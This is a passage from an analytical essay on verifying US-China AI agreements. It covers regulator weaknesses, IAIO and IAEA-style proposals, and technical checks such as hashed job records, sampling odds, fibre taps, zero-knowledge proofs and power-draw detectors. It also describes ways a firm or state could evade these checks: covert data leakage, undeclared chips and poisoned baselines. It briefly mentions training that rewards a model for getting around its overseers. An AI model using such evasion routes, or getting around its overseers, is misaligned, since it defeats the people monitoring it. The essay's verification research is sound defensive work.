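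It also has little federal law to enforce. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal rule specifically requires AI firms to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, promise to find and fix safety problems but do not promise to report them to a regulator.

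The American centre's budget is small. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts it at $10 million in fiscal 2026, while Lee and Hedlin put it at $15 million. Estimates of the British institute's budget range from almost six to about eight times as much, though it has no direct regulatory powers either. A bill in Congress would give the American centre $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

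A Chinese auditor would probably worry most about the centre's independence. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary directed the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The office that might one day vouch for American firms therefore has instructions to defend them against such regulation.

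The White House has also tightened its control of the centre. In April 2026 it removed the centre's new head after four days. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, although a joint British and American assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out later. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed reports in October of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. An Associated Press story carried by América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, says some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. They may be right, but those ties wouldn't make its assurances more convincing in Beijing.

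China has almost the opposite problem. Lee and Hedlin write that the government has broad authority over technology firms, and that the Cyberspace Administration recently began requiring safety tests, controls on models' behaviour and protection against loss of control. But the agency shares oversight of AI with the industry ministry, the science ministry, the national planning commission and others, and China has no specialised central body like the American one. Some agencies lack technical skill, and many of the most experienced people work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a firm's best models or inspect its records.

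Chinese officials have gone to laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, so the government is clearly paying attention. But a Chinese regulator might not report a violation that embarrassed the government, because the Communist Party controls every state agency. The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged backdoors in its chips, and American officials may suspect that the agency would be stricter with foreign firms than with Chinese ones.

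Even the planned incident channel depends on such bodies. Paul Triolo suggested to VOA that technical staff could run it through existing safety institutions or new regulators. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of certification can answer that it would give states a reason to build better regulators. ICAO also helps regulators improve. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, its staff and experts from four other countries trained officials there. If the American government wanted AI exports to continue, it might have to give its testing centre legal powers and more money. But the pressure would be weaker than in aviation, because few countries could easily do without American AI, whereas Kyrgyz airlines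 need access to other countries' airports.

The IAIO could also make its audits harder to cheat. It might give each regulator invented violations to find, much as officials test airport security by sending someone through with a fake weapon. This would show whether a regulator could detect violations, but not whether it would report a real one honestly.

Rival governments can check some of a national regulator's work themselves. Once a model is on sale or its weights are public, foreign testers can examine it without asking the regulator, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3. If a certified regulator had approved a model that helped with biological weapons, other governments could find out within weeks. Foreign testers can't do this for models that a firm uses only internally, and testing a finished model may reveal little about how the firm trained it.

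### An inspectorate like the IAEA

The obvious alternative is to let international inspectors monitor firms directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor firms and computing clusters, and help more countries benefit from AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. Belfield thinks this agency would differ from the IAIO in degree, not in kind.

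Belfield answers three common criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. Some critics say governments don't agree on the dangers of AI as they once did on nuclear weapons, and he replies that testing models will provide the evidence. Others say AI is only software and can't be tracked like uranium, and he replies that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of hardware and electricity, which inspectors can find. Others call the IAEA a failure, and he replies that it has been remarkably successful according to most assessments. His point about hardware is convincing for limits on computation, but it doesn't help an inspector who needs to know what a training run rewarded.

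The inspectors Belfield proposes would also be less intrusive than the comparison suggests. He puts inspections last in a gradual plan that starts with tests by national institutes, and notes that the IAEA took about 13 years to agree its model inspection rules. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters. They might, for instance, check randomly chosen racks of chips for signs that anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring equipment, which they could do without reading any training code.

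To persuade states to join, Belfield would make access to advanced chips depend on compliance. Only a few countries, all American allies or partners, make the chips and the machines needed to produce them, and several steps in the supply chain have only one company. The threat of losing access would weaken if Chinese firms learned to make comparable chips, or if better algorithms made large numbers of chips less important.

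Belfield thinks China would probably not be a member at first, because of its objections to chip controls, the general hostility between China and the United States, and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Like any club of allies, his agency would then protect American secrets from Chinese inspectors but provide no inspections in China. The IAIO has a better chance of including both countries, since neither would have to admit the other's nationals to its laboratories.

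The two proposals could be combined, with national regulators reading the code and training records while international inspectors count chips and check the monitoring equipment. The rival would no longer have to trust the regulator about how much computation a site had used, and the inspectors would learn few secrets that could help anyone train a model. Premise 5 therefore looks too strong, at least for limits on computation. For rules about training methods, the rival would still depend largely on the national regulator's word.

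## Checking compliance without seeing the secrets

If each country inspects its own firms, its rival has to trust the national regulator's account of how those firms train their models. Computer scientists have proposed an alternative called confidentiality-preserving verification, in which a machine examines a firm's secrets and outputs only whether the firm followed the rule. If this worked well enough, a strong monitor could check a firm thoroughly and still have almost nothing worth leaking, so premise 5 would be false.

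Arms control offers a small precedent. The radiation from a nuclear warhead can reveal a lot about its design, so a system called CIVET analyses the radiation readings on simple hardware, with software that both sides developed, and shows inspectors only "go" or "no go". *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes something similar for data centres.

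### An audit from start to finish

Suppose two rival states agree that firms may run only models that have passed certain safety tests. A firm in one state operates a large data centre, and inspectors from the other want to check it without seeing its models or its customers' data. An audit could go like this:

1. The data centre saves a record of each job, with the model, the input, the output and some technical settings.
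2. A device computes a hash of each record and sends it to the inspectors. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash. The firm keeps the record, but it can't change it later without the inspectors noticing.
3. Some weeks later, the inspectors pick 300 hashes at random.
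4. The firm loads the 300 original records into computers in a closed facility. The computers recalculate the hashes to confirm that these are the originals. They then repeat each job on the model that the firm declared, compare the outputs, and check that the model is on the approved list.
5. A single result leaves the facility: "rule kept" or "rule broken".

The firm has to seal its records before the inspectors choose, because otherwise it could falsify the chosen ones.

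A person who read the same 300 records would remember some of them, but engineers can write code that keeps only what it needs, and both sides can read every byte of that code before it runs (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*).

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal something, though. Ten such answers are enough to identify one value among 1,024, so a monitor that could ask any question would soon learn a firm's best hyperparameters. The two sides therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the machine. Model weights are much safer from this kind of questioning, because the 200 gigabytes in the earlier example contain 1.6 trillion bits and each answer reveals at most one.

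### How many checks are enough

If 1% of the sealed records break the rule, a randomly chosen record has a 99% chance of being innocent. The chance that 300 of them are all innocent is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Three hundred checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million, so the size of the data centre hardly matters.

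| Random checks | Chance of finding a violation if 1% of records break the rule | If 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

In the earlier invented example, cheating stopped being worthwhile at a 60% chance of detection. If 1% of records are in violation, 92 checks are enough to reach that chance. A large forbidden training run would be easier to find. If it used a fifth of the site's computing, and each record covered the same amount of computing, 14 checks would find part of it with 95% probability. But sampling is bad at finding rare events, such as one customer among millions who asks for help with a weapon.

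The calculation assumes that the records are complete. If the firm does forbidden work and seals no record of it, the share of bad records is zero, and three million checks will find nothing. Most of the engineering in these proposals is meant to make such omissions difficult.

It also assumes that the computers in the closed facility never make mistakes. If they detected only half of the violations they examined, 300 checks would succeed 78% of the time, and the inspectors would need about 600 to get back to 95%. False alarms may be worse. If the computers flagged one innocent record in 1,000, an honest firm would fail 26% of its audits, or 13 or 14 a year if the audits were weekly. Somebody would have to investigate each failure, perhaps by reading the records, which could expose the secrets the method was meant to protect.

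### Six ways to collect evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six approaches to checking rules on large-scale AI, which they take to mean the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. They drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. The third column of this table is an inference from how each approach works.

| Approach | How it would work | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
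|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Little if the chips are sound, a great deal if someone has tampered with them | Rivals may not trust the suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the work the firm declared | Hashes and a verdict | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
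| Analog sensors | Meters measure things like power use, and trusted computers rerun some of the declared work | How busy the site is, and a verdict | Needs unsolved technical problems fixed and separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations privately | Whatever an employee decides to pass on | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Whatever employees let slip | Some people lie well |
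| Intelligence services | Each state spies on the other | Possibly anything | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

A cheating state would have to get past all six checks. If each caught half of all violations, and they failed independently, together they would miss fewer than 2%. They wouldn't be entirely independent, because a small, disciplined secret programme could escape whistleblowers, interviewers and spies at once.

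The three approaches that rely on people need the least preparation. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware methods. But employees who come forward bring their knowledge of the firm's secrets with them, so only the technical approaches do much to address premise 5.

One technical method wouldn't require anyone to examine a firm's code, even inside a closed facility. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting how fast data can leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text to customers but would be too slow for a large training run, where distant chips have to keep exchanging updates to the weights.

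If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens per second and each token takes 200 bytes to send, the group needs a connection of about 51 megabytes per second. A full set of updates for a model with 100 billion weights is about 200 gigabytes, which would take more than an hour to send at that speed, and a conventional training run needs thousands of these exchanges. To check the limit, inspectors would need to examine the cables and switches, and would learn hardly anything about the models. The limit would become less effective if engineers found ways to train with much less communication, which many are already trying to do for commercial reasons.

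### Dedicated hardware and a neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose two ways to seal a data centre's records. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips. It runs a program in isolation, so that even the chip's owner can't look inside, and confirms to outsiders which program ran. The other adds devices to the network that would seal a record of all traffic. States could use both, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the whole system.

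In either case the firm would later take the original data to a neutral data centre, which the two states would build, maintain and guard together. Computers there would run the checks without showing the data to either side.

The inspectors could keep their tests secret too. They could run them on a firm's model in the neutral data centre, without the firm seeing the tests or the inspectors seeing the model.

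Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could within about five years, perhaps sooner, with serious effort. They think engineers could design, build and install the network devices in as little as several months of concentrated work. New features inside AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to produce the chips and firms would have to buy enough of them to matter.

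Existing confidential computing would be quicker, but it is probably not strong enough. Harack thinks it would be adequate for commercial models, but that relying on it might be "foolhardy" if the United States or China tried hard to break it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that it needs more research before governments can rely on it, partly because an attacker may learn secrets from a chip's power use or timing. There is also a political problem, because the best-known chips with this feature come from Nvidia, and the Chinese government has already alleged that Nvidia's products may contain backdoors.

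A neutral data centre would also concentrate the risk of theft, because it would receive the most sensitive files of firms in both countries and become a prime target for intelligence services. Sampling would reduce this risk, since the centre would hold only the records under examination and its operators could erase them afterwards.

### Network taps and isolated checking

Two related papers from 2026 try to avoid relying on any chip that both sides have to trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. A firm might secretly run a forbidden job, but the result is of little use until it leaves the building.

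Data travels through these cables as light in glass fibres. A splitter, made by fusing two fibres together, sends a copy of the light down a second path. It contains no electronics, so either side can inspect it with a microscope. A device reads the copied traffic, calculates hashes and sends them to the inspectors over a separate fibre. The firm puts a splitter on that fibre too, so it can see everything the inspectors receive and recalculate the hashes to check that the device has sent nothing else.

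The system must also stop either side from hiding messages in technical details of the traffic. The gateway rewrites those details using random numbers that both sides contribute to, so neither can control them, and it forwards the data at fixed times.

Cankaya's draft adds the closed facility, which would hold at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. Each set would be built from separately sourced parts. All would receive the same records and run the same checks, and no result would leave the facility unless every set produced the same one. If the firm had followed the rule, the inspectors would by default learn only which hashes the computers had checked.

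In Harack and colleagues' design, a neutral data centre would receive secrets from elsewhere. Cankaya prefers to put the closed facility inside the firm's own data centre, so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. The facility could be as small as three racks of servers, but every large data centre would need its own, with guards.

The checks repeat jobs, so the computers running the checks need to get exactly the same results as the original chips. AI chips add up long lists of rounded numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya thinks the firm can solve this for inference, the everyday use of a finished model, by logging a few settings, such as how many requests the chips processed together.

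Training is harder to check than inference. A reader of the draft objected that firms would have to re-engineer much of their software to make training runs exactly repeatable, which could drive serious work away from monitored sites. Cankaya replied that exact repetition is already normal, at least for inference. The reader accepted this but still thought training would be much harder. To another reader, Cankaya suggested starting with checks on inference and tests of finished models until methods for training are ready. For now, the design could show fairly convincingly which model a firm was running, but not how the firm had trained it.

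Exact repetition also matters because a firm could hide information in any small differences the computers have to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could send out 40 megabits per second this way without detection. At that rate, the firm could smuggle out a terabyte, the size of a large model, in under three days. They consider this by far the biggest remaining gap in the gateway, and better methods of repeating jobs could close most of it.

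### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. She holds one in each hand, puts her hands behind her back, swaps the balls or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be sure that the colours differ, but she still doesn't know which ball is red.

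An AI firm could use more complicated mathematics to prove that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer, without revealing any of the model's weights. Inspectors would not need a closed facility, because their computers would never handle the secrets.

The difficulty is that a proof can take far longer than the computation it verifies. According to Cankaya, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself takes about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP, which the same chip can do in roughly half a second.

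Proving everything a data centre does would therefore take far too much computing, but proving a random sample might be feasible. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips, or 0.05% of a site with 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of that day's requests had broken the rule. Each proof would take about ten times as long for a model 100 times as large, if the trend zkLLM showed in smaller models continued.

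These systems usually require the firm to publish the model's architecture, information that Anthropic withheld even from METR's embedded evaluators. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture of some image-recognition networks, so the proof reveals only their approximate size. The proofs also handle whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, and reproducing every rounding step inside a proof is an unsolved problem. A proof about a sealed record does not cover work that the firm never recorded.

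In a paper published on 24 November, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, divide verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, the first group includes interviews and site visits, the second zero-knowledge proofs, and the third network taps and chip features. Oversight would reveal the most to people and proofs the least, though infrastructure could reveal as little as a proof if the equipment does only what its builders claim. Shih and colleagues treat the three as complementary and say the mechanisms vary in maturity. They would start by turning each policy goal into a concrete claim that someone can check.

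### What engineers had tested by late 2026

The most detailed recent test is Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which used a probe clamped around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip to record its electric current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work, when the chip was answering requests or idle, and it learned to flag anything that looked different. The experiment also included forbidden training, some of it disguised in five ways.

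The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 training sessions that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work on the test day, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results are encouraging because a probe like this reveals very little about a firm's methods. But they come from one chip and a model with 168 million weights, hundreds of times smaller than the example model with 100 billion. Kimpson didn't test an operator who studied the detector and then adjusted its disguises. Older detectors, which learned from labelled examples of training, did much worse against some disguises that weren't in those examples.

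At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That estimate is very rough because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could reduce the number by watching only a sample of chips, but they would still need a quick way to dismiss most alarms without looking at the firm's work.

Kimpson found a more serious weakness in the recording of permitted work that the detector learns from. If inspectors forget to include some permitted activity, the detector usually raises constant alarms, so they notice the mistake. But if the operator contaminates the recording with training, the detector can miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore need close control over the chip during the first recording, even though later monitoring could be hands-off.

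Larger trials were under way by the middle of the year. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which uses network taps and repeated computation on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its findings, including failures. The paper is the builders' own account and gives no results for either project. It also says that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

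Harack reports that Anthropic, Britain's AISI and the non-profit OpenMined have also taken part in a demonstration. They inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from several organisations, without anyone having to hand over their data. He thinks that firms and AI institutes could use this approach at scale today. But the participants were cooperating, and none had the resources or motives of a rival government.

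The network gateway is still mostly a design. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They point to existing equipment that performs similar tasks at much higher speeds, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and the parts to cost less than that.

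The cost of a full system is much less certain. Cankaya's draft sets a target of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $5 billion of equipment, that would be less than $500 million, and ideally less than $50 million. Harack and colleagues leave open what it would cost to install their network devices widely.

A determined state could probably get around most of the technical methods for now. Baker and colleagues expect this to remain true of the chip features, network taps and sensors until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research, but that physical inspections could often replace them. A treaty signed next year would therefore have to rely heavily on inspectors visiting data centres, and their access would be limited, as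 it is in arms control.

### When the monitoring device is the spy

American intelligence services hid listening equipment in UNSCOM's radio relays in Iraq, so a government has good reason to distrust any device a rival wants to install in its data centres. A network tap would be especially sensitive because all the site's traffic passes through it.

Physically inspecting the hardware might not show whether it can be trusted. Cankaya reports that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have introduced flaws during chip manufacturing that are nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Harack and colleagues add that inspectors can't check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

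Simpler devices are easier to check. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly make some of the monitoring hardware in older chip factories, since sensors and network devices don't need the most advanced technology. The gateway design instead assumes that each side's chips may be hostile. The firm sees every signal that leaves the tap and forwards it through its own equipment, so a hidden transmitter would have trouble getting a message out.

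The closed facility is the greater danger because the inspecting state's computers would handle readable model weights and training data there. Cankaya notes that a few bits leaked from this facility could matter. Even a deliberate malfunction could convey a little information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many malfunctions to tolerate. Designers can be less strict outside the closed facility, because a firm that smuggled out only a few bits of a forbidden model would gain very little.

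Sensors that work as agreed may also reveal when and how heavily a firm uses its computers, though this would not help an engineer train a better model. A year of power readings could show a rival when a firm starts its large training runs and how long they last. The number of hashes could show how busy a site is, unless the device sends them at a constant rate.

### Computers that nobody has declared

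A state could obey every rule at its declared sites and train a forbidden model elsewhere. Every method that attaches equipment to a data centre requires inspectors to know where the data centre is. When a reader pointed this out, Cankaya agreed that it was very important but treated it as a separate, largely political problem.

Inspectors who miss a small share of a country's chips could miss a large training run. If a country has a million AI chips and inspectors account for 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, on the assumptions used earlier to estimate training computation. That is about three times the EU's threshold.

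Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, while a state can spread its chips over several buildings and train one model across all of them. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none are removed.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think governments could introduce all of these methods in about a year, and they suggest that the same methods could help monitor later international agreements. However, they designed the methods for American export controls, so China would probably see them as a tool for enforcing those controls. The methods would also do little about chips that Chinese firms make at home.

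Since chip counts reveal little about training methods, this part of the problem hardly supports the worry about proliferation.

### Rules that a machine can't write

A closed facility can check only the rule it is given. Baker and colleagues stress that confirming a model meets a technical rule doesn't show that the rule reduces the danger. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and a firm trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using the new method that makes training ten times as efficient. The facility would correctly report that the firm kept the rule, although the model would be as capable as one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP using older methods.

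The same technology could give some help to the people who set the threshold. A closed facility could confirm how much computation the firm used and its benchmark score, the two figures needed to estimate its algorithmic efficiency. Cankaya's design also lets inspectors test old records against new rules, so a firm couldn't be sure that something that passed this year would still pass next year.

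Rules about training methods are harder to check. To verify that a firm didn't reward a model for getting around its overseers, a program would have to read the training code and data and determine what they reward. Some researchers are experimenting with AI models as inspectors. In one protocol, Agentic Witnessing, the model reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". But a firm might write its files to mislead the model, and each state would have to trust a model that its rival had also approved.

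Somebody also has to tell the AI inspector what to look for. If only one firm knows about a new and dangerous way of training models, the people who write the test need to hear about it from that firm or its government. At least a few people would still have to learn what the leading firms were doing, so premise 5 is considerably stronger for rules about training than for limits on computation or lists of approved models. It looks weak for those two, because a machine could give a clear answer once engineers had built and tested it.
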